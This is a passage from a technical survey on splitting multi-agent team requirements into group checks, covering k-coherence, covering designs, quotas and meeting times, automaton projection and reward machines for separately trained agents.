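The projection test examines one team at a time and allows each group its own requirement. A narrower notion, k-coherence, applies the same requirement to every group of k agents. A requirement is *k-coherent* if it holds for a team exactly when it holds for every subset of k agents. Jarmo Kontinen introduced the notion in 2010 for dependence logic, which uses team semantics, and *Aspects of Coherence in Dependence Logic* (Barlag, Hannula and colleagues, 2026) investigates which formulas are k-coherent. In dependence logic, a team is a set of assignments of values to variables, so the definition also applies to a team of agents when each agent has one assignment.

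A requirement is k-coherent if a team satisfies it exactly when every group of k agents in the team does. In dependence logic, every formula is downward closed, meaning that if a team satisfies it, so do all the team's subsets. We therefore only need to check that every team violating the requirement contains k agents who violate it by themselves. Minimum separation is 2-coherent because two robots less than 2 metres apart break the rule wherever the others are. "At most two switches are on" is 3-coherent because any three switches that are on already break it. Outside dependence logic, we must also check downward closure, which "at least one agent stays on watch" lacks.

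Every k-coherent requirement passes the projection test on the groups of k agents, because applying the requirement to each of those groups is an exact split. The converse is false. For the fruit-collecting robots, "the team collects x fruits" splits exactly into "come back full" for each robot, but it is not k-coherent for any k below N.

A proof that separation is 2-coherent covers teams of every size, but a projection test run for ten agents has to be repeated for eleven.

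One can often find k from the requirement's wording. If the requirement says "for every k agents, …" and the rest compares only those k agents with one another, it is k-coherent. Barlag and colleagues prove something close to the converse for quantifier-free formulas of dependence logic. Such a formula is k-coherent for some k exactly when one can rewrite it in ordinary first-order logic, and the rewritten formula can always take the form "for all …, …". This form carries over to requirements on agents, but the number k doesn't transfer directly because their "for all" ranges over data values.

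There is no general procedure for finding k. Barlag and colleagues show that, for any fixed k of 2 or more, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary formula of dependence logic is k-coherent. For quantifier-free formulas, a systematic search will eventually detect any formula that is not k-coherent, but it may run forever on one that is. Whether a better procedure exists is an open problem. In practice, one has to find k by reasoning about the particular requirement.

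Durand and colleagues note that joining requirements with "and" preserves k-coherence, so if one part of a requirement is 2-coherent and the other 3-coherent, groups of three suffice for both. "Always" also preserves k-coherence, so "always at least 2 metres apart" is still 2-coherent.

"Or" can destroy coherence entirely when it lets the team divide between the alternatives. Suppose seven robots form a ring, with two radio channels available, and neighbours interfere if they use the same channel. The robots must be able to divide into two squads, one per channel, with no interference inside either squad. The condition on each squad, "no two members interfere", is 2-coherent. Any six of the robots satisfy the full requirement, because removing one robot leaves a chain that can alternate between the channels, but all seven together can't satisfy it because a ring can only alternate if it has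 an even number of robots. For any larger k, a longer ring with an odd number of robots shows that checking every group of k is still not enough. As an exception, Durand and colleagues mention that coherence survives if one of the two alternatives is 1-coherent, meaning that it is only a rule for individual agents.

### Choosing groups that include every pair

Suppose φ is k-coherent and each group satisfies it. Then any k agents in the same group also satisfy it, so φ holds for the whole team if every set of k agents lies inside some group. If some k agents share no group, they may be able to violate φ without the other agents interfering, in which case every group satisfies φ but the whole team does not. A requirement that constrains every k agents therefore needs a cover in which each set of k agents lies inside some group.

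If ten agents are split into a group of four and a group of six, the groups contain 6 + 15 = 21 of the 45 pairs of agents. Five groups of two contain only 5. No split into two or more groups can include all 45 pairs, because two agents in different groups form a pair that no group contains.

With overlapping groups of four, how many groups does it take? Each agent has to meet nine others, and every group introduces it to three, so it must belong to at least three groups. Ten agents with three memberships each fill 30 places, and 30/4 is 7.5, so at least eight groups are necessary. This is the Schönheim bound, which Gordon, Kuperberg and Patashnik (1995), in *New constructions for covering designs*, describe as the best general lower bound. For v agents in groups of g it is

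⌈(v/g) × ⌈(v − 1)/(g − 1)⌉⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The true minimum for ten agents in groups of four is nine. A greedy method, which keeps adding the group with the most missing pairs, finds a cover of that size:

{1,2,3,4}, {1,5,6,7}, {1,8,9,10}, {2,3,5,8}, {2,3,6,9}, {2,3,7,10}, {4,5,6,10}, {4,7,8,9}, {5,6,8,9}

Gordon and colleagues tabulate the best covers known for teams of up to 32. *Generalized covering designs and clique coverings* (2010) reports that the exact minimum for pairs is known whenever the team is at most 13/4 times the size of a group. The table below gives the minimums for ten agents. Its last column assumes 100 states per agent, as in the earlier warehouse calculation.

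| Agents per group | Groups needed to include every pair | Groups needed to include every three agents | Joint states per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | Impossible | 10⁴ |
| 3 | 17 | 120 | 10⁶ |
| 4 | 9 | 30 | 10⁸ |
| 5 | 6 | 17 | 10¹⁰ |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 10¹² |
| 7 | 3 | 6 | 10¹⁴ |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 10²⁰ |

Larger groups require fewer checks but more total work. The 45 pairs have 450,000 joint states between them, while the nine groups of four have 900 million. If a requirement is 2-coherent, checking pairs takes by far the least work. Using larger groups would need another justification, such as avoiding the extra caution that Kanno and colleagues associate with small groups.

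For many teams, the groups don't need to include every pair of agents. In a platoon of ten cars that cannot overtake, only neighbours can collide, so the groups need to include only nine of the 45 pairs. Three groups of four, {1,2,3,4}, {4,5,6,7} and {7,8,9,10}, include all nine. It therefore helps to find out which agents can interfere with one another before choosing a cover, though the safety argument then assumes that the answer is correct.

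### Two theorems that seem to conflict

Two papers from early 2026 seem to disagree about whether safety can be checked in parts. In January, *Semantic Fusion* (Zaichyk, 2026) presented a theorem that one can verify global safety from each agent's limited view. In March, *Safety is Non-Compositional* proved that agents which are safe individually can be unsafe together.

The March paper models a system as a set of capabilities and rules. A rule fires when all its preconditions are present and adds a capability that is never lost. A set of capabilities is safe if the rules never lead from it to anything forbidden. The three-capability case described earlier shows that safety in this sense is not union closed. This failure couldn't occur if every rule had a single precondition, because some agent would reach alone any capability that the team reached together.

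This rules out checking the agents one at a time but not in groups, and another theorem in the same paper indicates how large the groups must be. Any subset of a safe set is safe, so every unsafe set contains a *minimal unsafe set*, one that becomes safe if any capability is removed. A team is unsafe exactly when its members' combined capabilities include a minimal unsafe set. If the largest minimal unsafe set has m capabilities, then choosing one agent who holds each capability in the set that the team includes gives a group of at most m agents that is already unsafe. Safety in this model is therefore m-coherent.

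The paper's example is a travel-booking system with twelve capabilities. If the last capability, a discounted bundle offer, were forbidden, four agents that respectively hold the user's profile, the flight search, the hotel search and the visa check could reach it together, but no three of them could. Following the rules backwards shows that no minimal unsafe set has more than four members, so checking every group of four agents would be enough, but checking every pair would not.

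The paper also states that detecting new capabilities in a coalition "cannot be decomposed into independent sub-checks on individual agents or pairs". The basis for this claim is a proof that the detection problem is P-complete, which suggests that parallel computers can't speed it up much but is little evidence about whether checking small groups of agents is enough. In the three-capability example, checking the only pair finds the problem. The paper also states that deciding whether a given set is minimal unsafe is coNP-complete, but its own fast algorithm for applying the rules can decide this with one run on the whole set and one run with each capability left out in turn. The difficulty is in listing all the minimal unsafe sets, because there can be exponentially many.

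The paper reports that rules with several preconditions appeared in 42.6% of 900 recorded tool-use runs from two public benchmarks. An automatic rule identified the dependencies in the larger benchmark, and human annotators working on a 10% sample agreed well with each other. These were ordinary dependencies between tools and did not lead to anything forbidden, so the figure is better evidence for the model's assumption about rules than a measure of danger, and it does not determine m.

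In Zaichyk's framework, agents share a memory of statements, and each agent can read and write only the statements in its own *slice*. Each update must pass a validity check before it enters the memory. An agent's local record matches the shared history as seen through its slice, apart from delays, if updates are valid and stay within their author's slice, every relevant update eventually arrives, and agents merge each update once and in order. Under these conditions, by the theorem, if the slices together cover all the statements and every agent's record satisfies a safety property, the whole system satisfies it.

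As stated, this is too strong. Suppose one agent's slice contains "robot 1 is on the bridge" and another's contains "robot 2 is on the bridge". The slices cover both statements, but neither agent can tell whether the robots are ever on the bridge together. The full proof, in an appendix, takes a run that violates the property and projects it onto one agent's slice. The next step is the claim that the projected run still violates the property, on the grounds that the property refers only to statements in that slice. The result therefore depends on one slice containing every statement in the property. Covering every statement does not guarantee this, because the property's statements can be split between slices.

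Under this assumption, the two theorems are compatible. The March paper assesses each agent by its capabilities in isolation, whereas Zaichyk assesses each agent by what it sees of the joint run and requires at least one agent to see everything the property mentions. If one agent's slice of the run included both capabilities from the three-capability example, or just the forbidden one, its record would show the violation.

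The theorem allows evidence from a local view to be carried over to the joint run, once someone has split the requirement into parts that each fit inside a slice. It does not reduce the number of agents that must be considered together. The March theorem applies only to its own model, where capabilities accumulate and are never lost. In other models, an agent whose job is to block others could make an unsafe team safe by joining it, and the argument about minimal unsafe sets would then fail.

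Zaichyk's simulation doesn't test the gap, and none of its reported measurements concerns the slice-by-slice theorem. It ran 250 search-and-rescue agents through 11,325 updates. The system accepted no invalid updates, and every agent's memory was consistent with the shared one. In the correctness tests, the 200 relay and rescue agents could read all seven kinds of statement in the system, so any property would have fit within a single slice.

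For ten robots that must keep their distance from each other, the slices would have to cover every pair, and the nine groups of four listed above would do so. Each group can be assigned to a different one of its members, leaving one robot unassigned. Each robot would then need to see only its own position and those of three others, and at least one robot would still see both positions in any given pair.

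## Strengthening a requirement that does not split

When an exact split would need groups too large to design or check, builders can replace the team requirement with a stricter one that does split. The stricter requirement still guarantees the original, but it rules out some behaviours that the original allowed. There are usually many such replacements, and they rule out different behaviours.

### Behaviours that are acceptable whatever the others do

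The *restricted projection* keeps a group behaviour only if every joint behaviour that contains it is acceptable, whereas the ordinary projection requires only one to be acceptable. Brorholt and colleagues illustrate this with the two-agent system behind the bridge example. Robot 1's restricted projection is {0}, because 1 occurs in the unsafe state 11 as well as in the safe state 10. Projecting the unacceptable joint behaviours onto the group and deleting the results from the group's possible behaviours gives the same set. The only unacceptable state here is 11, so this deletes 1 from robot 1's behaviours.

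This is sound because if robot 1 stays at 0, the joint state is 00 or 01, and both are safe. The ordinary projection does not guarantee safety, because it lets both robots move to 1 at once.

If even one group satisfies its restricted projection of φ, the whole team satisfies φ, so restricting both robots is unnecessary. In the paper's theorem, the designer avoids this by first writing φ as a conjunction with one part per agent, and each agent is responsible only for its own part.

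For the three switches, of which at most two may be on, the restricted projection onto agents 1 and 2 is 00, 01 and 10. It excludes 11 because the third switch might be on as well. Forbidding that one pair to be on together is enough for soundness, and anything further costs more:

| Sound requirement | Acceptable states kept, out of 7 | Acceptable states lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 are never both on | 6 | 110 |
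| 1 is never on together with 2 or with 3 | 5 | 110, 101 |
| No two are ever on together | 4 | 110, 101, 011 |
| 3 is always off | 4 | 001, 011, 101 |

Any of the three pairs would work in the first row, but each choice loses a different state. If agents 1 and 2 often need to be on together, it is better to forbid a different pair. The count in the table gives every state equal weight, so it understates the loss for a team that would have spent half its time in 110.

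Restricted projection often rules out every option for a group. If robots must keep a minimum separation, for example, no position is acceptable for a single robot, because another robot might stand too close to it. The method works when one group can guarantee the requirement by itself, for instance by staying off the bridge or staying on watch. Otherwise the groups need what Brorholt and colleagues call coordination, meaning a prior agreement on who does what, not communication at run time. They describe finding suitable requirements for the individual agents as "an art" and leave automating it to future work.

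### Fitting a box inside the acceptable behaviours

If two groups share no agent, their joint behaviours form a grid. Each row is a behaviour of group 1, each column is a behaviour of group 2, and each cell is the joint behaviour that combines them. A sound split selects some rows and some columns so that every cell where they cross meets the original requirement. With more groups, the grid has one dimension per group, and the selection is a box.

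The bridge gives a grid of two rows and two columns with one bad cell. The largest boxes are the row where robot 1 stays off and the column where robot 2 stays off. Each contains two cells, and neither contains the other. A split that improved on both would have to include both, so it would also include the bad cell. There are therefore usually several strengthenings that cannot be enlarged, and no single best one.

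The smallest useful box has a single cell, which corresponds to choosing one acceptable joint plan and telling each group to carry out its part. So a team with a plan that is certain to work also has a sound split that it can meet. But that split leaves the groups no room to adapt when a robot is late or a corridor is blocked. Larger boxes give them that room. Three standard ways to build larger boxes are to agree in advance on each group's share of a budget, on a time, or on one of several alternatives.

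### Quotas for a shared budget

Suppose five groups may together draw at most 100 units of power. Any one group may draw 100 if the others draw nothing, so the ordinary projection gives each group a limit of 100, and the five together could draw 500. Quotas that add up to 100 are sound, because groups that stay within them draw at most 100 in total. However, quotas of 20 each forbid the groups from drawing 40, 10, 10, 10 and 10, although the total is only 80.

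Equal quotas exclude far more than that example suggests. If every division of the power counts equally, equal quotas for n groups keep n!/nⁿ of the acceptable divisions. That is 50% for two groups, 3.84% for five and 0.036% for ten. No other quotas keep a larger share, because the share is proportional to the product of the quotas, which for a fixed sum is greatest when they are equal.

Keeping the largest share of the acceptable divisions isn't always the right aim, though. Quotas of 40, 15, 15, 15 and 15 keep only 2.43% of them, but the ones kept include 40-10-10-10-10. If the first group regularly needs 40 units, the unequal quotas are better.

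A split by quotas is impossible to meet when some group needs more than its quota. If the needs are constant and add up to at most 100, the solution is to give each group at least what it needs and divide up the remainder. Now suppose the needs vary, and each of five groups needs 40 units on a different weekday and 10 on the other four. The team never needs more than 80, but constant quotas would have to add up to 200. If the peaks are predictable, the quotas can change daily, with 40 for the group at its peak and 15 for each of the others. If they aren't, no timetable works, and the groups have to communicate.

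The same arithmetic applies to errors in position. *A Communication Consistent Approach to Signal Temporal Logic Task Decomposition* (Marchesini, Liu and colleagues, 2024) considers robots that must hold a formation but can exchange data only with robots in radio range. Suppose robot 4 must stay within 60 cm of a given position relative to robot 1, and the two are out of range. If robots 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4 are in range of each other, the requirement on the distant pair can be replaced by one on each of these neighbouring pairs. The offsets between neighbours add up to the offset between robots 1 and 4, and the errors add up in the same way, so a tolerance of 20 cm for each neighbouring pair keeps the total error within 60 cm.

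In the paper, the tolerance for each pair is a region of any bounded shape with flat sides. Each neighbouring pair gets a scaled copy of the original region. The scaling factors must add up to at most 1 for the split to be sound, so each factor is that pair's share of the permitted error. Relaying a requirement through more robots leaves each pair with less tolerance.

### A fixed time in place of "eventually, all together"

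Fixing a time for the robots to gather at the depot, such as noon, splits the requirement into one per robot. The split is sound as long as the chosen time lies within the original window, but it excludes every run in which the team gathers only at other times.

Suppose three robots must all be present together at one or more of ten moments, and count every pattern of presence and absence equally. About 74% of the patterns meet this requirement. Strengthening it by fixing the moment leaves 12.5% of all patterns, which is about 17% of those that were acceptable before.

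Charitidou and Dimarogonas give two versions of this repair. One sets a single instant at which the requirement must hold, and the other replaces "eventually" with "always" over part of the window. In their simulation of five agents, each planning alone, agents 4 and 5 must come close together at some point between times 3 and 7, and agents 2 and 5 between times 8 and 10. The first version fixes the meetings at times 7 and 9. The second requires the agents to be in position throughout 5–7 and 9–10. In both cases the agents met the team requirement without communicating.

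The paper offers the second version as an alternative because fixing an instant in advance can be conservative. For the same positions, though, the second version is stricter, since agents in position throughout 5–7 are also in position at 7. In the depot example, requiring "always" over two of the ten moments would keep only about 2% of the acceptable patterns. The longer interval does protect against inaccurate clocks, because agents whose clocks disagree slightly will still be in position together for part of it.

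A badly chosen meeting time can make an easy requirement impossible. Suppose three robots can reach the depot after 12, 20 and 35 minutes, and one of them must leave at minute 50. They can meet at any time from minute 35 to minute 50, but not at minute 30. Minute 42 is a sensible choice because it leaves several minutes for delays on either side. No fixed time works if one robot is free only in the morning on some days and only in the afternoon on others, and nobody knows in advance which. The team could still gather every day if the other robots waited to hear from that one.

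Another option is to let a planner that considers the whole team choose the time. Yang, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Control Synthesis from Global Temporal Logic Tasks with Synchronous Satisfaction Requirements*, describe a farm where two of three robots with cameras must be in the same field together, starting at some step from 3 to 7. There are three possible pairs and five starting steps, so an engineer who fixed both by hand would keep one of 15 options. Their planner leaves both open while it computes trajectories for all the robots, and favours plans with better synchronisation. Each robot then has a definite trajectory to follow. The planning is still a joint problem, so this saves none of the work of considering all the agents at once.

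### A branch assigned in advance

If a team must "all do A, or all do B", its designer can choose A and require it of every group. This keeps one of the two acceptable combinations, or one of m if there are m alternatives.

When the alternatives concern different agents, assigning a branch means naming the agent responsible. "At least one robot is on watch" becomes "robot 1 is on watch". This frees the other robots, but the requirement fails if robot 1 breaks down. In the table of switches, "3 is always off" strengthens the requirement in the same way. It keeps four states, while the requirement on a pair keeps six, so assigning a responsibility to a slightly larger group can keep considerably more states than assigning it to one agent.

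If the chosen branch becomes impossible to meet, so does the split requirement, even when another branch could still be met. The chosen branch can be impossible from the start if the designer assigns it to robots that can't carry it out. Leahy and colleagues reduce that risk by using a solver for logical constraints to choose the branches and the sub-teams together. Their solver treats the constraints conservatively, which brings trade-offs, but planning for the resulting sub-teams is significantly faster.

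Much of the loss comes from choosing a plan too early. *A Reactive Redistribution Mechanism for STL Tasks in Multi-Agent Systems* (Marchesini, Moro and colleagues, 2026), where STL stands for signal temporal logic, gives the example of two plans that begin with the same task. "Do S and then A, or do S and then B" means the same as "do S, and then A or B". The first form seems to require the team to choose a plan before it starts. The second shows that the team can finish S and then choose, by which time it may know that an obstacle or a failed robot has ruled out A. The paper's algorithm applies this rewriting throughout a requirement, assuming that the tasks fall into successive time periods that don't overlap.

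Postponing choices can make a team much more likely to succeed. Suppose a mission has three stages with two options each, and each option has an independent one-in-ten chance of being blocked. A team that fixes all its choices at the start succeeds with probability 0.9³, or about 73%. If it can see what is blocked before each stage, it fails a stage only when both options are blocked, so it completes the mission with probability 0.99³, or about 97%. But every group must learn of the same choice before acting on it, so postponing the decision requires some communication again.

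### Choosing the parameters, and checking that the parts are compatible

Quotas, times and tolerances are numbers, so an optimiser can choose them once someone has decided what to optimise. In Charitidou and Dimarogonas's method, each sub-team gets a box of permitted states, and the boxes must be small enough that every combination of states within them meets the team requirement. The general version maximises the sum of the boxes' volumes. The version that is practical to compute maximises the sum of their half-widths, and each of these optimisations took 0.052 seconds on average in the five-agent simulation.

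Maximising the sum of the widths or the sum of the areas doesn't ensure a fair division. In the simulation, the squared distance between agents 3 and 4 must stay at or below 0.2. If each agent keeps to a square, the half-widths of the two squares can add up to at most about 0.316. Giving each agent 0.158 gives the same sum of widths as giving one agent 0.316 and the other zero, though an agent with a half-width of zero would have to hold a position perfectly. The sum of the areas is a worse criterion because it is twice as large for the lopsided division. All the agents in the published simulation got squares of non-zero size, but the objective doesn't guarantee this. Maximising the product of the widths, or the smallest width, would rule out the lopsided division.

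Marchesini, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Communication-Constrained STL Task Decomposition through Convex Optimization*, also choose boxes of maximal volume, and exclude combinations of tasks that conflict. For example, robot 2 cannot always be within 1 metre of robot 1 during minutes 0 to 10 and also be 3 metres east of it at some moment between minutes 4 and 6. The conflict is less obvious if two shorter "always" requirements each rule out the eastern position and their time windows together cover minutes 4 to 6. The longer 2024 paper identifies five types of conflict between tasks on pairs of robots and conjectures that there are no others. It doesn't cover conflicts between those tasks and tasks on single robots.

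The 2026 method keeps the tolerances as variables in a convex optimisation problem, a kind that computers can solve efficiently, and recomputes the split as robots move in and out of radio range. The tolerances along each chain of robots must fit inside the tolerance of the original pair, and each pair of neighbours must be able to stay in range. Two further conditions prevent conflicts:

- Several chains may pass through the same two robots. These two then get one box that serves every chain, and it must lie inside any requirement that they already had.
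- Chains may also form a loop. The offsets around a loop always add up to zero, so the boxes must contain offsets that do so too. Three robots can't each be 2 metres east of the next one around a triangle.

The 2024 paper avoids loops by switching off radio links until the remaining ones form a tree. Allowing loops gives the optimiser more links to choose from but adds variables for every loop. In both papers, the proof establishes that the new tasks imply the old ones, but not that the robots can carry out the new tasks. Marchesini and colleagues assume that a suitable controller exists whenever the tasks are compatible with the radio links, and cite earlier work that constructs such controllers.

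Choosing different groups can also reduce the loss. Kanno and colleagues tested this on a simulated ring of 12 agents, each with a pump that also feeds a neighbour's tank. Each group has to keep its water levels within limits whatever the pumps outside it do, though it may assume a little more about one of those pumps. The table shows the worst margin over all the groups, and a negative margin means that at least one group has no plan guaranteed to work.

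| Groups | Worst margin | Longest computation for one group |
|---|---|---|
| 12 single agents | −2.18 | 0.34 s |
| 3 groups of four | −1.76 | 5.28 s |
| 2 groups of six | +1.24 | 27.28 s |
| The whole network | +2.83 | 161.89 s |
| Groups of 4, 2, 3 and 3, chosen to suit the limits | +0.82 | 5.44 s |

Some agents had strict limits and others loose ones. A group failed when an agent with strict limits received water from outside the group. In the last row, the boundaries are placed so that the agents receiving water from outside their group have loose limits. These groups succeeded with at most four agents each, and took about a fifth as long as groups of six. Equal groups of four failed because of where their boundaries fell, but an engineer who saw only that failure might have concluded that four agents were too few.

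If every strengthening excludes too much acceptable behaviour, one can keep the joint requirement and divide only the computation. In *Multi-Agent Temporal Logic Planning via Penalty Functions and Block-Coordinate Optimization*, Vlahakis, Bahari Kordabad and colleagues (2026) adjust one agent's plan at a time, increasing the penalty for violating the joint requirement from round to round. This excludes no acceptable behaviour in advance. But each agent's plan is good only in combination with the others, so nobody can redesign or verify one group without considering the rest.

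## Dividing a task with ordered steps among agents

Groups can coordinate without communicating by agreeing on a time in advance, but the plan fails if somebody is late. If the task consists of steps, the agents can wait for one another's steps instead of acting at a set time. "Robot 2 sets off once robot 1 has handed over the pallet" works whether the loading takes five minutes or fifty. A split of such a task has to preserve the order of the steps, and whether it does depends mostly on which agents can observe which steps.

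### Projecting an automaton and recombining the parts

A finite automaton can represent a task with ordered steps. Its states are the stages of the task, and each arrow between states is labeled with an event, such as "load" or "deliver". The acceptable runs are the sequences of events along paths of arrows from the initial state. Each agent has a *local event set*, the set of events it can observe or cause. An event in more than one local event set is *shared*.

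In the task "load, hand over, deliver", robot 1 observes the loading, robot 2 observes the delivery, and both observe the handover. *Natural projection* produces an agent's subtask by deleting every arrow whose event the agent can't observe and merging the two states that the arrow joined. Robot 1's subtask is "load, hand over", and robot 2's is "hand over, deliver".

*Parallel composition* then recombines the subtasks by running them side by side. An unshared event can happen whenever its owner's subtask allows it. A shared event can happen only when the subtasks of all the agents that share it allow it, and it advances all those subtasks at once. In the example, robot 2 can do nothing until the handover, and the handover can't happen until robot 1 has loaded. The recombined automaton allows exactly the original sequence.

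Without the handover, the task is just "load, deliver", where robot 1 observes only the loading and robot 2 only the delivery. Robot 2's subtask is "deliver", with no reference to loading, so the recombined automaton also allows "deliver, load". *Synchronized Task Decomposition for Cooperative Multi-agent Systems* uses a task of this form to show that not every task can be divided.

This is the earlier projection test applied to sequences of events, and the split fails because "deliver, load" comes back.

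### When the recombined task matches the original

Karimadini and Lin call a task decomposable if the recombined automaton is *bisimilar* to the original. This means one can pair states of the two automata so that the initial states form a pair and, from any pair, each automaton can match every event of the other so that the two reach another pair.

Bisimilarity is a stricter test than allowing the same sequences. Suppose robot 1 may find a "fragile" label on a parcel. If it does, both robots lift the parcel and then strap it down. Otherwise they only lift it. Robot 1 observes all three events, but robot 2 observes only the lifting and the strapping. After a lift, robot 2's subtask can be in either of two states, one where strapping comes next and one where nothing does. If the parcel is fragile and robot 2's subtask is in the second state, the strapping can't happen and the team is stuck.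 The recombined automaton allows the same sequences as the original but isn't bisimilar to it, because it can get stuck where the original can't.

Karimadini and Lin give four conditions for decomposability, which in words are roughly these:

1. If the task offers a choice between two events, either some agent observes both, or the task also allows both to happen, in either order. Without this, two robots that may each take the last battery could both set off for it.
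2. If one event can directly follow another, either some agent observes both, or the task allows them in either order with the same continuations afterwards. "Load, deliver" fails here.
3. If two acceptable runs begin with the same shared event, as seen by two agents that share it, then combining one agent's part of the first run with another agent's part of the second must not produce an unacceptable run. Suppose robot 1 loads glass or steel, both robots observe "go", and robot 2 must then drive slowly with glass and fast with steel. Robot 2 can't tell which it was, so the recombined task allows "glass, go, fast".
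4. If the same event can take an agent's subtask to two different states, both states must allow the same continuations. The fragile parcel fails here.

The first three conditions are meant to stop the recombined task from allowing anything the original forbids. *Synchronized Task Decomposition* concludes that if they hold, and each agent's controller stays within its subtask, the team stays within the task. This is soundness for a safety requirement, which a team that stops halfway also satisfies. To guarantee that the team can do everything the task calls for, the fourth condition must also hold, and each controller must reproduce its whole subtask.

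Karimadini and Lin present the four conditions as necessary and sufficient for any number of agents, but a small case satisfies all four and still fails. Suppose one of three bells, a, b or c, may ring, and only once. Robot 1 hears a and b, robot 2 hears b and c, and robot 3 hears a and c. The task can be drawn as an automaton with two states, "not yet" and "done", and an arrow from the first to the second for each bell. Robot 1 can't hear c, so projection merges the two states, and the arrows for a and b become loops that robot 1 can follow forever. The same happens to the other two robots, so the recombined automaton lets the bells ring any number of times. If the task is drawn with a separate final state for each bell, the recombined automaton is exact, even though both drawings describe the same task. Building the recombined automaton and comparing it with the original is therefore safer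 than relying on the conditions alone.

### Sharing another event

The simplest repair for "load, deliver" is to let robot 2 observe the loading. Its subtask then becomes "load, deliver", and the split is exact. A shared event between the two steps, like the handover, also works. A shared event after both steps, as in "load, deliver, report", does not, because the robots can still deliver before loading and then report together.

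Karimadini and Lin (2011), in *Communicate only when necessary*, study which events to share when a task isn't decomposable. In one of their examples, belt A feeds belt B, which fills a bin. To keep material from piling up on belt B, belt B must start before belt A and stop after it. Each belt's controller initially observes only its own starts and stops, plus one signal from the bin, so neither can check the order of the two starts or the two stops. Sharing one event from each pair makes the task decomposable, for example by telling belt B's controller when belt A starts and stops.

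Every shared event needs a communication link, and an agent may have to wait for the others. Sharing every event with every agent would always work, but the paper notes that this amounts to centralised control. To repair violations of the first two conditions, its algorithm repeatedly shares whichever event appears in the most faulty pairs. The paper states that this adds the fewest possible links.

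The algorithm doesn't always share the fewest events possible. Suppose robot 1 owns the events p, q, r and m, robot 2 owns x, y and z, and the task is "p, x, m, y, q, r, z, m". The algorithm shares m first because m appears in three faulty pairs, more than any other event. The three remaining faulty pairs (p and x, y and q, r and z) have no event in common, so it has to share at least four events. Sharing x, y and z with robot 1 would have been enough. For a small task, it is worth trying the alternatives by hand.

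Extra links can also break a split. If robot 2 observed only the strapping of the fragile parcel, it would wait until strapping was called for, and the split would be exact. Telling it about the lifting as well creates the ambiguity described above, which goes away if it is also told about the label. Karimadini and Lin therefore remove redundant links before adding new ones. If the new links cause new violations, finding the smallest repair may take an exhaustive search.

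### Reward machines for separate training

So far the subtasks have been specifications for controllers that somebody designs. *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Neary, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses the same kind of split to train agents separately. A reward machine is an automaton that tracks progress through a task, like the monitors in *DistSPECTRL*, and issues rewards. Here the reward is 1 when the task is complete and 0 before that. Each agent gets its own reward machine by projection from the team's.

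The main example is a grid with coloured barriers. Agent 1 has to reach a goal behind a red barrier, which opens only when agents 2 and 3 stand on a red button together. Agent 3 can't reach that button until an agent presses a green one, and agent 2 can't reach the green one until an agent presses a yellow one.

| Agent | Observes | Subtask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yellow button, red button, goal | Press yellow, wait for red, go to the goal |
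| 2 | Yellow, green and red buttons, and whether it is itself standing on red | Wait for yellow, press green, stand on red until it activates |
| 3 | Green and red buttons, and whether it is itself standing on red | Wait for green, stand on red until it activates |

No agent observes everything, but for each pair of steps whose order matters, at least one agent observes both. Agent 1 doesn't need to observe the green button, because agent 2 makes sure that green comes after yellow, and agent 3 doesn't head for the red button until the green one has been pressed. If agent 1 didn't observe the yellow button, its subtask would no longer include pressing that button, and the team would never get started.

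The decomposition condition is again bisimilarity, but now the states in which the task is complete must also match. If the condition holds, a sequence of events completes the team's task exactly when each agent's part of the sequence completes that agent's subtask. The theorem also includes the claim that every subtask is incomplete whenever the team's task is incomplete. This is too strong, because one incomplete subtask is enough for the team to fail. For example, agent 3 has finished its subtask once the red button activates, even if agent 1 then never reaches the goal.

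An algorithm can check bisimilarity in time proportional to the number of events times the combined size of the two automata. But the recombined automaton can grow exponentially with the number of agents, as a central task monitor can. If the check fails, Neary and colleagues suggest adding events to the local event sets and trying again.

For the result to hold in the environment, the events must also split among the agents. A shared event must occur exactly when every agent that shares it registers it from its own position and its own stage of the task. The agents then confirm shared events with one another before moving on. The paper also assumes that each agent's movements depend only on its own state and action. This assumption fails if, for example, robots block each other in a corridor.

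Each agent trains alone, with a simulated signal in place of its teammates. Whenever the agent registers a shared event, the signal confirms the event with probability 0.3, so each teammate seems to do its part after a random delay. After training, the agents run together and synchronise with their actual teammates.

The experiments used 10 × 10 grids, with a 2% chance of slipping to a neighbouring cell on each move, and 10 runs per task:

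- In a two-agent task, the agents had to meet and then go to separate goals. Separate training needed more than an order of magnitude fewer training steps than one learner controlling both agents. A hierarchical method, in which each agent learns both which option to choose and how to carry it out, did slightly better.
- In a ten-agent version, separate training quickly produced an effective team. The hierarchical method and plain independent learning did not produce a successful one within the allowed training.
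- In the buttons task, the separately trained team finished 20 steps sooner than the hierarchical one. Neary and colleagues didn't run the central learner on this task, because a policy for three agents would have required storing about two billion values.

These results are encouraging for tasks where the agents rarely need each other, the case the method is designed for. However, the test problems were small and discrete, and people had chosen their reward machines and event sets well. The comparison shows that a good split can make learning much easier, but it does not show how often a new task will have one.

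### From individual success to team success

Suppose that in joint runs of the team, agent i completes its subtask with probability pᵢ. If the split is exact, the team succeeds when all N agents do, so it can't succeed more often than its least reliable member. For a lower bound, consider the failures. The team fails only if at least one agent fails, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities:

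P(team fails) ≤ (1 − p₁) + … + (1 − p_N)

Subtracting both sides from 1 gives the lower bound, and together the two bounds are

p₁ + … + p_N − (N − 1) ≤ P(team succeeds) ≤ the smallest pᵢ

If the left side is negative, the lower bound is 0. For three agents that each succeed 95% of the time, the team's success rate ranges from 85%, if no two agents ever fail in the same run, to 95%, if they always fail together. Tightening either bound requires knowing how the agents' failures are related.

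The lower bound needs only soundness, so it also applies to a strengthened split. The upper bound needs only completeness.

In the theorem of Neary and colleagues, each individual probability is the probability that an agent completes its subtask when *the whole team* follows its joint policy from a given starting state. These probabilities have to come from joint runs, because an agent's success rate when it trains alone is a different quantity. In training, an agent that only has to wait for its teammates gets its confirmation after about 3.3 attempts on average, since each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3. In the team, its teammates may first have to cross the grid, so an agent with a limited battery might succeed in training but fail in the joint run.

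Success rates from training can carry over to the joint runs if the simulated signals behave like the real ones in every way that affects the agent's success. This assumption about the teammates needs its own evidence. The other conditions of the theorem also have to hold during the joint runs. If a message about a shared event gets lost, one agent may move on while another is still waiting, and the rewards they record no longer correspond to the team's. All the probabilities must also refer to the same time limit, because a subtask finished after the team's deadline doesn't count toward the team's success.

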